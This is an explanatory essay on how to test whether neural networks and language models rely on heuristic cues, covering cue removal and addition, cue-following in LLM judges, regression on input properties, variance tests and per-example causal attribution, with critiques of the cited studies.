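Kim and colleagues object that this method doesn't fully account for low-level texture. The validation scores support this objection, since about half of the measured texture survived the filter. A retained accuracy of 80% could therefore mean either that the network hardly needs texture or that enough texture remained for it to use.

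Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. A loss of accuracy depends on how much the model relies on a cue and how much information about the category the operation destroys. If shuffling destroys more information than filtering, it will cause a larger loss even in a network that relies equally on shape and texture. The shape and texture scores don't solve this problem. For instance, moving an image sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score, though anyone can still see what it shows.

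Jiang and colleagues therefore estimate the damage on a common scale. They describe each image by a fixed set of simple measurements and calculate how separable the categories are, which is the scatter between the category averages divided by the scatter within the categories. Their index is:

damage = 1 − (separability of altered images / separability of intact images)

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which removes texture, with a smooth warping that distorts shape, at strengths that did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested retained less accuracy under blurring than under warping. This suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

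This doesn't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues used warping instead of shuffling and ordinary blur instead of the bilateral filter, so the new operations may have contributed to the reversal. Blur also weakens edges, and in their own check it lowered one of the two shape measures to 0.57. The index also depends on the chosen measurements. If these are less sensitive to blur than a CNN is, two images with the same damage score may not be equally hard for the CNN.

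The evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper makes. Shuffling lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with basic training far more than tile borders alone do, so the model depends heavily on how details are arranged over short distances. Whether it depends more on shape than on texture varies with the operations used to remove them. A tester who ranks the two cues should report results for several strengths of each operation and state how much each operation also removed other cues.

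### Adding a cue that should not matter

Some cues are impossible to remove without ruining the task. For example, a language model might solve maths problems by using every number in the question. This heuristic often works because textbook problems contain few unnecessary numbers. Deleting a number would usually make the problem unsolvable, but a tester can add one that should not affect the answer.

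Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, did this with Math500, a set of 500 maths problems. They had a language model add one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each problem and called the result Math500-Noop. One original problem defines a function *f* and asks for *f*(−2) + *f*(−1) + *f*(0). The altered version also states that *a* = 7 and *b* = −5, although neither letter appears anywhere else in the problem. The measure is:

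relative loss = (accuracy on Math500 − accuracy on Math500-Noop) / accuracy on Math500

This is 1 minus the retained accuracy, with an added cue in place of a removed one.

Fu and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its relative loss on the altered problems fell from 39% to about 17%. A model that solves 300 of the original problems would solve 183 of the altered ones with a 39% loss and about 249 with a 17% loss.

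They also trained the base version of this model in two ways on the same maths data. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, produced higher accuracy on the original problems, while reinforcement learning produced higher accuracy on the altered ones. Choosing between the two models by accuracy on the original problems alone would therefore have favoured the one that handled irrelevant numbers less well.

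Fu and colleagues interpret the relative loss as reliance on spurious features. As evidence, they report a negative correlation (−0.68) between the relative loss and the number of tested tasks in which the model's answers depended on its written reasoning and not on misleading hints in the question. However, the correlation comes from at most eight checkpoints in two training runs, and its p-value of 0.065 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

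The loss in accuracy could also come from distraction. A model might misread a longer question, or use some of its reasoning on the extra condition, without following any rule about numbers. The formula can't distinguish these explanations because it only counts right and wrong answers, but the content of the wrong answers can help. If the model uses every number in the problem, changing the irrelevant 7 to a 9 should change its answer in a predictable way. If extra text merely distracts it, an irrelevant remark of the same length without numbers should lower accuracy about as much. Researchers should also check the altered problems by hand, since a condition written by a language model could accidentally change what a problem means.

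### Following a cue and depending on it

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) ran controls of this kind on language models that act as judges. When an AI agent fails at a task, the judge reads a log of the agent's steps and names the step where the agent went wrong. This should require comparing steps. For instance, if the agent claims to have found a book, the judge has to check whether earlier steps show that it did.

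One set of 311 logs comes from an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. In each log, an instruction deliberately inserted into the agent's prompt caused an error at a known step. This left an accidental cue, because in 310 of the logs the agent's written reasoning ends at the faulty step. A judge could therefore find the error in those logs by picking the last step with reasoning, without reading the text.

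That is a fact about the logs, and it doesn't show that any judge uses the cue. To find out, Xu and Gao had a language model write plausible reasoning for every empty step after the error. The last step with reasoning was now step 30, the end of the log, while the error stayed where it was. They then measured how often judges followed the cue:

follow rate = answers that moved to the cue's new step / answers that were at the cue's old step

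| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers that moved to step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% | 0 of 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% | 0 of 178 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained on the logs | 51.4% | 46.9% | 1 of 159 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, first run | 99.7% | 64.0% | 7 of 309 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, second run | 99.7% | 68.8% | 7 of 309 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained, first run | 100.0% | 2.3% | 26 of 310 |
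| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained, second run | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0 of 309 |

The judges GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these logs, didn't follow the cue, although it predicted the right answer almost perfectly. None of their 361 correct answers moved to step 30, and their accuracy fell by only 4 and 9 points, respectively.

The trained models had learned from other logs in the same set, with the correct answers. Their near-perfect scores were 41 points above GPT-4.1's, so a leaderboard would have ranked them as much better judges. When the cue moved, the smaller model failed on almost every log, and the larger one lost 31 to 36 points. Both models therefore depended on the cue, but they rarely followed it, since at most 8.4% of their answers moved to step 30.

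Distraction explains little of this loss. Before training, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points to the same added text. A simple word-based classifier, which scores each step separately and therefore can't see where the reasoning stops, lost 9 points. Xu and Gao also added one generic sentence instead of task-related reasoning. When they added it to the steps after the error, the trained models lost between 1 and 59 points. When they added it to the steps before the error, which leaves the end of the reasoning in place, the two trained models they tested lost nothing. The size of the effect depends on the model and on the text. In its second run, for example, Qwen3-8B lost 1 point to the generic sentence and 31 to the task-related reasoning. All these results come from one agent and one way of inserting errors.

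Removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy by 44 points for GPT-4.1 and by 84 to 92 points for the trained models, but it would have been a poor test of this cue. The reasoning also contains the agent's mistaken claims, so even a judge that compared steps properly would lose accuracy without it. Moving the cue leaves those claims in place.

A low follow rate rules out only the exact rule the tester had in mind. After the cue moved, the smaller model most often named step 29, which accounted for 216 of the 304 answers it lost in its first run and 175 of the 309 in its second. It may have learned a looser rule about where the reasoning ends, which a count of answers at step 30 would miss. The drop in accuracy shows the dependence whatever the rule is, but doesn't identify the rule.

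## Finding out which inputs the heuristic governs

Conflict proportion and retained accuracy are both averages over the inputs a tester happened to choose. An average can hide large differences between inputs, as it would for the car-wash questions, where the answers depended on the distance. To predict the answer to a new question, an investigator instead needs a function that gives the probability of a heuristic answer from the input's properties.

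### Fitting the function

The investigator starts by listing properties that might affect whether the model relies on the heuristic, with a reason for each. A model may rely on a heuristic when the general mechanism needs many steps (difficulty), when the input is long, when the training data contained few inputs of that kind (frequency), or when the answer is still many steps away (distance from the goal). For the sentences about the key, a natural candidate is the number of words between subject and verb.

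Logistic regression then estimates how each property changes the odds of a heuristic answer. If P is the probability of that answer, the odds are P / (1 − P), and the formula is:

log odds = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a property and each b is its coefficient. Suppose the fit for the sentences is −2.1 + 0.7 × words. With three words between subject and verb, the sum is 0, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the model follows the nearest noun half the time. Each further word adds 0.7, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. Four words give odds of about 2 to 1 (67%), and six give about 8 to 1 (89%). If the formula has several properties, each coefficient is the change in the sum when its property increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Its size depends on the unit, so researchers who want to compare properties usually rescale them to have the same spread.

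The regression should predict whether the model gave the heuristic's answer, not whether it was wrong, because errors have many causes. Most published regressions predict accuracy, so they show where a model fails but give only indirect evidence about whether a heuristic is responsible.

Several answers to one item also carry less information than the same number of answers to different items. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore gives each maths problem its own baseline in the regression and calculates the uncertainty from whole groups of answers to the same problem. Separate baselines suit properties that vary between answers to one problem, such as how uncertain the model was on that run. They absorb the effect of any property of the problem itself, such as its length, so only the grouping helps when studying those properties.

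### Frequency and difficulty in shift ciphers

A well-known regression of this kind concerns shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose this task in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* because it separates difficulty from frequency. A shift of 13 takes the most steps if one can count in either direction, but it is the most common shift on the internet, where forums use it to hide spoilers.

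GPT-4 decoded 500 seven-letter strings one letter at a time, with every string encoded with each of the 25 alphabet shifts. The strings ranged from words like "shrines" to nonsense like "xcbrouw". A regression then predicted whether each final answer was correct.

| Property | What an effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct output as English text | The model favours likely words |
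| Frequency of the shift in web text | The model has memorised common shifts |
| The shift or 26 minus the shift, whichever is smaller | The model counts in the shorter direction and sometimes slips |
| The shift | The model only counts backwards and sometimes slips |
| Probability of the encoded input | Nothing in particular (a control) |

Every property except the control had a statistically significant effect. Varying only the output's probability moved accuracy from 26% to 70%. The regression's predictions also followed the main trends in GPT-4's accuracy on strings set aside for testing. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 combined memorisation with a noisy form of real reasoning.

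The evidence for the frequency term comes largely from a shift of 13. As Prabhakar and colleagues note, frequency and simplicity usually go together at other shifts, so separating their effects depends on 13. But 13 is also unusual because shifting 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter. GPT-4 sometimes shifted by the right number of places in the wrong direction. At 13, that mistake still gives the right letter, which could raise accuracy there without any memorisation.

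GPT-4's written steps provide better evidence. With likely words, it decoded some letters wrongly and still gave the right final word in 55 of 100 cases at a shift of 13, compared with 34 at a shift of 4. With nonsense strings, the figures were 19 and 1. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 seems to have had another way to reach the answer that didn't depend on the letters it had just written. The regression couldn't have shown this, because it used only the final answers.

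*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the GPT-4 test on OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13 when the output was a likely word, but better at 13 when it wasn't. The shift's frequency could still affect the odds of a correct answer equally in both cases, because a constant effect on the odds barely changes accuracy when a model gets nearly everything right. For example, doubling the odds raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, but only from 98% to 99%.

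*Strategy-Induct* (2026) compared accuracy by shift in a newer group of models, including several reasoning models. Prompts containing a strategy for the task helped more at the less common shifts, possibly because they included instructions for counting past the end of the alphabet. Larger shifts move more letters past the end, so mistakes with those letters would also look like an effect of the number of steps.

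### Distance from the goal

The idea that models rely on heuristics early and reason properly later comes from *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024). Its word problems combined statements such as "Walter has 2 more apples than Peggy" with a question about how many apples Judy has. At each step, the model had to choose which statement to use. Some statements were distractors that matched a heuristic, such as one about Judy's mother, which shares a name with the question but doesn't help answer it.

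Aoki and colleagues gave four models the correct steps up to some point and recorded the next choice:

distractor share = distractors chosen / (distractors chosen + useful statements chosen)

A model choosing at random between the two would have a share of 0.5. The share was typically above that, and it was larger when more steps remained. The trend was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models can plan only a limited number of steps ahead and use heuristics when the answer is further away.

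However, all these problems had five steps, so a model with more steps left had always taken fewer. The same trend would appear if models improved as the written solution grew, and regression can't separate two properties that always change together. Mixing problems of different lengths would help, because after two steps a five-step problem has three left and a seven-step problem has five.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by varying the distance while always asking for the first step. It tested several models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and o3. Each problem listed facts such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi" and asked for the next step in proving a conclusion. The paper measured distance by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to find which first step leads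 to the goal. If only one first step is possible, the lookahead is 1, however long the proof.

The accuracy of R1 and o3 began to collapse at a lookahead between 10 and 64. It settled near one half with two possible first steps and near one quarter with four. Rameshkumar and colleagues interpret this as random guessing, but a model that always chose the branch listed first would get the same scores if the order of the list was unrelated to the answer. Shuffling the list would distinguish these explanations, since only the choices of a model that always picks the first branch would follow the order.

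Distance matters for these models, but the study doesn't show that a heuristic takes over. Problem length explains part of the effect, because problems with a larger lookahead contain more facts. In a related task, the models had to trace a path through a list of connections. Accuracy fell as the path got longer even when it never branched, although it fell less than with branches. When the list gave the connections in the right order, all the models were nearly perfect, so part of the difficulty was finding the next connection in a long, disordered list.

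The hardest steps can also come late. *LEAD* (2026) examined a puzzle in which red and blue checkers must swap places. Two of the hardest moves for the reasoning model o4-mini were numbers 16 and 17, and the hardest for GPT-5.2, in a larger version, was number 63. o4-mini's errors came mainly from miscounting the red checkers in a long row. For this puzzle, row length would be a better candidate property than distance from the goal.

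*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that a wrong first step made a wrong final answer more likely in the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. This result does not show whether a heuristic caused the wrong first step.

### Varying properties independently

A tester who builds the inputs can vary their properties independently. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) does this for ciphers by combining different shifts with English words and random letters. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) does it on a larger scale, with logic puzzles for 22 reasoning models. Each puzzle describes several people and then gives a series of statements that change their clothes, location and other attributes. The question is about one person after the last change.

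Kaiser and colleagues separately varied the difficulty d (which sets the number of people and attributes), the number of statements N, and the share of statements ρ that affect the person in question. The regression for GPT-5 was:

log odds of a correct answer = 17.34 − 0.39d − 5.11 log₁₀N − 7.04ρ + 5.62ρ²

Raising the difficulty by 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.68, and doubling the number of statements multiplies them by about 0.21. At a difficulty of 5 with half the statements relevant, the formula predicts 99% accuracy for 50 statements and 74% for 250. The squared term allows accuracy to fall and then recover as the share of relevant statements grows. The term was necessary for most models because they were least accurate when the puzzle mixed relevant and irrelevant statements.

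Independent variation doesn't explain why a coefficient has the value it has. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the steepest coefficient for length, −9.15, but this largely reflects how much it writes rather than how quickly it loses track of long puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues limited every model to about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the puzzle and the reasoning together. On the longest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of space in 268 of 350 cases, compared with 32 of 350 for GPT-5.

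The formula is also unreliable outside the range of the data. It implies GPT-5 would fall to 50% accuracy at 383 statements, but no puzzle had more than 250. Kaiser and colleagues also didn't test whether the properties interact, for instance whether irrelevant statements lower accuracy more in longer puzzles.

Describing the irrelevant material in more detail may also help. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), reasoning models became less accurate and wrote more as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't make the models write more, so similarity and length should be separate terms.

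### Predicting probabilities from simple statistics

Regression can also predict the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this for about 1,400 snapshots of language models at different points in training. The largest model had 12 billion parameters. They took words in ordinary sentences and used three predictors:

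- how common the word is (its frequency)
- how probable it is after the four preceding words, judging by counts in a large body of text (its 5-gram probability)
- how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it

The same phases appeared in every model. Frequency came to dominate early in training, and at its peak the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The effect of frequency then shrank while that of the 5-gram probability grew. The share of variance explained fell, but stayed at 50% or more even in the largest models. This share was almost the same on words that Michaelov and colleagues had held out of the fitting, so the regression hadn't merely overfit.

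Overlapping predictors required care. One measure of similarity correlated with word frequency at almost 0.7, and another at about 0.35. On their own, the two measures followed different paths during training, but most of the difference disappeared when frequency and 5-gram probability were in the same regression. The first measure had been picking up frequency as well as meaning.

The 98% figure doesn't mean that a model used heuristics for 98% of its predictions, because a perfect predictor of English would also give common words higher probabilities, since they occur more often. In ordinary sentences, simple statistics and a deeper understanding of the text usually favour the same words, so this regression has the same limitation as a high score on ordinary inputs. The figure also describes models at an early stage of training, not finished ones. The more telling result is that the models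 continued to give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would predict.

### Telling switching from chance

Suppose a model gives the heuristic's answer to 65% of conflict inputs, and none of the listed properties predicts which ones. Its choice of answer might depend on an unlisted property, or it might be random. To find out, the investigator can write ten rewordings of every item and count how many get the heuristic's answer. Each item then has a score from 0 to 10, and the mean is 6.5.

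If every item has a probability of 0.65, the scores behave like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. About four items in five score between 5 and 8, and the variance across items is:

10 × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 2.3

If 65% of the items always get the heuristic's answer and the rest never do, every score is 10 or 0. The variance is then:

0.65 × (10 − 6.5)² + 0.35 × (0 − 6.5)² ≈ 22.8

Real results will often fall in between. For n rewordings and a mean probability p, the general formula is:

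variance = n × p × (1 − p) + n × (n − 1) × V

V is the variance of the items' own probabilities, so it is 0 if all items have the same probability. Suppose the model switches imperfectly, giving the heuristic's answer 95% of the time on two thirds of the items and 5% of the time on the rest. The mean count is still 6.5, but the variance of the counts falls to about 18.5. If half the items have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.4, the variance of the counts is about 7.9.

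A large variance rules out the idea that all items are alike, but it doesn't establish switching, because the two mechanisms' contributions can also differ from item to item under blending, which spreads the scores too. A histogram of the scores helps somewhat. Many scores between 2 and 8, with more variance than chance would produce, suggest that the items differ by degrees. Two clusters near 0 and 10 fit switching, but they also fit blending in a model with little randomness, since the mechanisms' combined score would then decide the answer every time, even if it were just above or below zero.

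Training on the same mix of solutions can produce either pattern. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained models on school maths problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. In one version of the data, each problem had only one kind of solution. In the other, each problem had both. They then measured the probability that a model would use code on each test problem. When each training problem had one kind of solution, these probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 as training went on. When each had both, the probabilities were much more balanced. Neither kind of solution is a heuristic, but the variance test is meant to detect this same difference.

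### Rewordings, noise and deterministic models

The number of items limits what the test can detect. If chance alone explains the variance, its measured value will usually be between about 1.7 and 2.9 on 100 items, but could easily be from 1 to 4 on 20 items. Twenty items are enough to tell a variance of 2.3 from one of 22.8, but not to detect a small group of items that behave differently.

The rewordings can also make the variance too low or too high. Suppose a model switches when four or more words separate the subject from the verb, and the rewordings vary that number. If the versions of each sentence fall randomly on either side of the boundary, the variance will be about 2.3, and a model with a fixed rule will seem to answer by chance. This danger is realistic, since Nguyen and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could change the path a model chose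 through a graph. The rewordings should therefore keep every listed property constant. But if they are too similar, a model with little randomness will give the same answer to all ten, and the variance will be close to 22.8 whatever governs the answers.

Running each rewording several times separates these sources of variation. If repeated runs of one wording give the same answer but different wordings of the same item give different answers, something in the wording governs the answer, and the investigator can look for it. If repeated runs of one wording give different answers, the variation comes from randomness in how the model chooses its words.

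A deterministic model, such as one set to always print its most probable word, gives the same answer every time. Ten runs of one wording would give a score of 0 or 10 and a variance of 22.8 by construction, so repetition is useless. If the model's probabilities are available, the investigator can compare the two answers directly:

margin = log P(heuristic's answer) − log P(general mechanism's answer)

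Margins are consistent with switching if they form two separate groups, one well above zero and one well below, and with blending if they spread continuously through zero. If all the margins are about the same, the items don't differ, and if the model samples its words at random, chance determines which answer it gives to each item.

A margin can also reflect a general preference for one answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) measured such preferences by giving small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random letters and asking which shift had produced them. Each model assigned higher probabilities to some shifts, which differed between models, although the letters gave no evidence for any shift. An investigator can use such inputs to measure this baseline preference and subtract it from the margins. If a model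 reasons before answering, its final probabilities depend heavily on the reasoning it has just written, so sampling several complete runs is more informative.

### Testing the rule on new inputs

An investigator who can see only a deterministic model's answers can still test an assignment rule, which is a rule, stated before the test, for which inputs each mechanism handles. An example is "the heuristic determines the answer if and only if four or more words separate the subject from the verb". Suppose 70% of new conflict sentences get the heuristic's answer. Always predicting that answer would be right 70% of the time, so an assignment rule that is right 71% of the time explains almost nothing. If the rule is right 96% of the time, the property it uses governs the answers or is closely related to one that does.

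The sentences have to be new because anyone who tries enough properties will find one that seems to work. If an investigator tests 20 unrelated properties and none of them matters, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance. Moving the boundary from four words to five after looking at the answers also makes a false positive more likely. The investigator can explore the first set of answers freely, as long as they fix the property and the boundary before collecting a second set. If several rules pass this second test, comparing the likelihood each assigns to held-out answers can help to choose between them.

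The new inputs should also separate the chosen property from others that usually accompany it. Longer gaps between subject and verb tend to contain more nouns, so a rule based on the number of words in the gap might succeed because the model is sensitive to nouns. Sentences with only one noun in a long gap would test this. Even if the rule still holds, it predicts the model's answers without identifying the computation that produces them. The model might lose track of the subject over long gaps, or it might keep track of the subject but give it less weight. Intervening on the model's internal states can test whether it uses different mechanisms for the two groups of inputs.

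## Attributing a single answer to a heuristic

Suppose a model writes "are" after "The key to the old wooden kitchen cabinets", as the four-word assignment rule predicts. This doesn't show that the plural noun "cabinets" caused the answer. The model might also have written "are" if the noun had been "cabinet", for instance because it slightly prefers "are" in long sentences.

"Smoking causes cancer" is a claim about a general tendency, while "smoking caused Bill's cancer" is a claim about one event. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) illustrates the difference with this example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Conflict proportions, retained accuracy and regressions support claims about tendencies, but a claim about one answer needs a test on the input that produced it.

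### Effects on one input and effects on average

The per-example effect is the change in the model's output on one particular input when one cue or one internal component changes:

per-example effect = score on the original input − score on the edited input

The score can be the log-probability of an answer or the margin between two answers. The average effect is the mean of these differences over many inputs, and it can be very different from the effect on any single input.

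Suppose a tester removes a cue from 1,000 inputs. The score for the heuristic's answer falls by 2 on 500 inputs and rises by 2 on the other 500. The average effect is 0, so the tester might report that the model ignores the cue, even though removing it changed the score on every input. This could happen with the word "not", which might raise a model's score for "contradiction" when it appears in one sentence of a pair and lower it when it appears in both.

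An average effect above zero doesn't show that the cue influenced a particular answer. An average effect of 2 could come from 100 inputs with an effect of 20 and 900 with none. In that case, the cue didn't influence the answer for most inputs.

### Editing one cue on one input

To measure a cue's effect on a single answer, the investigator edits only that cue in the input and compares the answer and its score before and after the edit. Any single edit may have effects of its own, so the investigator repeats the test with several edits of the same cue and reports how much the results vary.

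Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested language models in this way on 155 physics problems. They wrote four versions of each problem, which differed only in one detail, and used algebra software to confirm that this detail can't affect the answer. In one problem, the model must find the torque on system A, which has a lever arm of 0.4 m and a force of 20 N at 60 degrees. The correct answer is 6.928 N·m. The problem also mentions the torque of a separate system B, and only this number changes between versions. The table lists how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell from its value in the original version in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

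| Torque of system B | Qwen's answer | Drop for Qwen | Llama's answer | Drop for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (original) | 13.86 | – | 8 | – |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | 10.03 | 8 | 2.00 |
| 10.0 | 8 | −0.53 | 8 | −0.78 |
| 14.0 | 8 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.19 |

The drops are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A drop of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 10.03 nats divides it by about 23,000. Qwen's three drops average 3.5 nats, which isn't close to any of them, because nearly all of the total comes from the edit that brought B's torque within 0.4% of the correct answer. An investigator who had tried only the 10.0 edit would have found almost no effect.

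Mishra and colleagues summarise each problem by its largest drop in score and count the model as sensitive if that drop is at least 0.5 nats. By this measure, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 problems and Llama on 32. But the largest of three drops tends to be above zero even when the edits change the score only at random. For a claim about one answer, it is better to list all three drops.

A model's answer and its score for the correct answer can also change separately. Llama answered 8 every time, although its score for the correct answer fell by 2 nats in one version. On a kinetic energy problem, Qwen gave the right answer in all four versions while its score for that answer fell by 1.03 nats. In the torque problem, changing 3.5 to 10.0 changed Qwen's answer from 13.86 to 8 but barely changed its score for the correct answer.

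That last result is less surprising given that Qwen was never close to giving the correct answer. On the original version, it gave the exact string "6.928 N*m" a probability of about 2 in 10²⁰, perhaps partly because it writes the unit differently in its own replies. A probability that small can fall by a factor of 23,000 without affecting what the model writes. To explain why Qwen wrote 13.86 in one version and 6.84 in another, an investigator should compare the log-probabilities of those two answers.

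### Edits that change more than the cue

Editing the torque problem takes only one new number, but most cues in ordinary language are harder to remove cleanly, as *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) illustrates. Its method searches for cues automatically and then checks whether a classifier uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, on the sentence pairs of MNLI and then applied the method to both.

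GPT-4o first proposed 625 possible cues, each written as a short piece of code that detects it. Statistical tests and the removal of duplicates reduced these to ten, each associated with a particular label. For example, negation words in the second sentence were associated with "contradiction". Ravuru and Srivastava then screened the ten on examples where the cue was present but its usual label was wrong. If a classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, it may be using the cue.

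All ten cues passed this screening for both classifiers. But the screening compares different sentences, which may differ in more than the cue, so Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove each cue from individual examples without changing the correct label. They used code to check that the cue was gone and a second language model to check the label. A cue counted as verified if removing it lowered the probability of its usual label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Nine of the ten cues were verified for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

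These verdicts are about average effects. Removing negation words from 421 sentence pairs lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by an average of about 8 points, and the reported test statistic implies a standard deviation of roughly 28 points across pairs. The mean and standard deviation would be about the same if negation words had fully determined the prediction in 8% of the pairs and had no effect in the other 92%. The average is therefore good evidence that BERT uses negation words, but weak evidence that a negation word influenced any particular prediction.

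The only cue that failed for both classifiers combines a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second. Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negation words did. But Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 usable pairs, and by their own calculation a test that small would detect an effect of this size about a third of the time. They interpret the result to mean that neither classifier uses the cue, but the data can't rule out a real effect that the sample was too small to detect.

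The edits often changed more than one thing. In one example, the first sentence is about Nepalese temples and the second says that none of them may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". To remove one cue, GPT-4o deleted the word "all" twice from the first sentence, replaced "neither" and "nor" with "cannot", and changed the ending to say that the style "is unknown". This removed four of the ten cues, so if the prediction had changed, nobody could have told which of the four was responsible.

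Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and call the measured effect an upper limit on what each cue contributes alone. That holds only if the cues removed together all shift the prediction in the same direction. If one of the others made "contradiction" less likely, the combined effect would be smaller than the target cue's own. Their results on toxic-comment classifiers show that the difference can matter. All ten cues passed for BERT with joint removal, but the interjection cue no longer passed when they removed it and preserved the others.

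A human reviewer also checked 100 accepted edits, 50 of them from MNLI. The original label was still correct in 94 of the edits, but in only 45 of the 50 from MNLI. Some failures were subtle, such as softening "never" to "rarely". A few bad edits have little effect on an average over hundreds of pairs, but a 10% chance that an edit changed the correct answer seriously weakens a claim about one answer that depends on that edit alone. The investigator should read every edit and also make a control edit, which rewrites about as much text but leaves the cue in place.

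Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on reviews labelled positive or negative, where they expected to find no shortcuts. They tested 13 cues, each a group of words such as "stupid" and "terrible", and none had a significant effect. They conclude that the models had learned to ignore these words. But the edits had to keep the review's sentiment, so a review edited to remove "terrible" probably still contained something equally negative. A long negative review usually contains several such words, and a model that relied on all of them could make the same prediction after any one was removed.

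### When one cause is enough without the other

An answer is overdetermined when two causes are each sufficient to produce it, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If we tested for causes by removing one rock at a time, we would conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

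In preemption, one cause acts first and prevents the other from acting. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Researchers have found something similar in language models, where a backup component that had contributed little takes over when they disable the component that normally does the job. Mueller notes that an investigator will usually miss the backup unless they disable the main component first. The main component is also easy to miss if the backup replaces it completely.

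Mueller recommends removing sets of components as well as single ones. Twenty components have over a million combinations, so testing every set is rarely feasible. He suggests a search that adds one component to the set at a time. He also recommends the reverse test, which is to activate a component on an input where it is normally inactive. If this produces the answer, the component can be sufficient even though removing it elsewhere made no difference.

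How often this problem occurs is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, as opposed to preemption, in large language models. When several components favour the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each one still has a measurable effect on the score, even if removing it would not change the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers "yes" when the following score exceeds zero:

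score = shortcut + general mechanism − 1

On one input, the shortcut contributes 2 and the general mechanism contributes 3. Removing a part sets its contribution to 0.

| Parts removed | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 | Yes |
| Shortcut | 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 | Yes |
| General mechanism | 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Both | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | No |

Single removal tests whether the model would have answered differently without one part. Removing either part alone leaves the answer unchanged, but the score falls by 2 without the shortcut and by 3 without the general mechanism, so both parts supported the answer. Joint removal tests whether the answer depends on the two parts together. It does, because removing both lowers the score by 5 and changes the answer to "no".

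Neither test divides the credit between the parts, but Shapley values, which come from game theory, do. A part's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the parts are added one at a time, over every possible order. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the part added first changes the answer from 0 to 1, and the part added second changes nothing. Each part comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2. On the score, the shortcut adds 2 and the general mechanism adds 3 in either order, so their Shapley values are 2 and 3.

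Two parts can get equal credit for an answer whether either one is enough or both are needed. If the formula subtracted 4 instead of 1, the full score would be 1, and removing either part would make it negative. The model would then need both parts to answer "yes", but each would still have a Shapley value of 1/2. Removing one part at a time distinguishes the two cases, since it changes the answer only when the model needs both.

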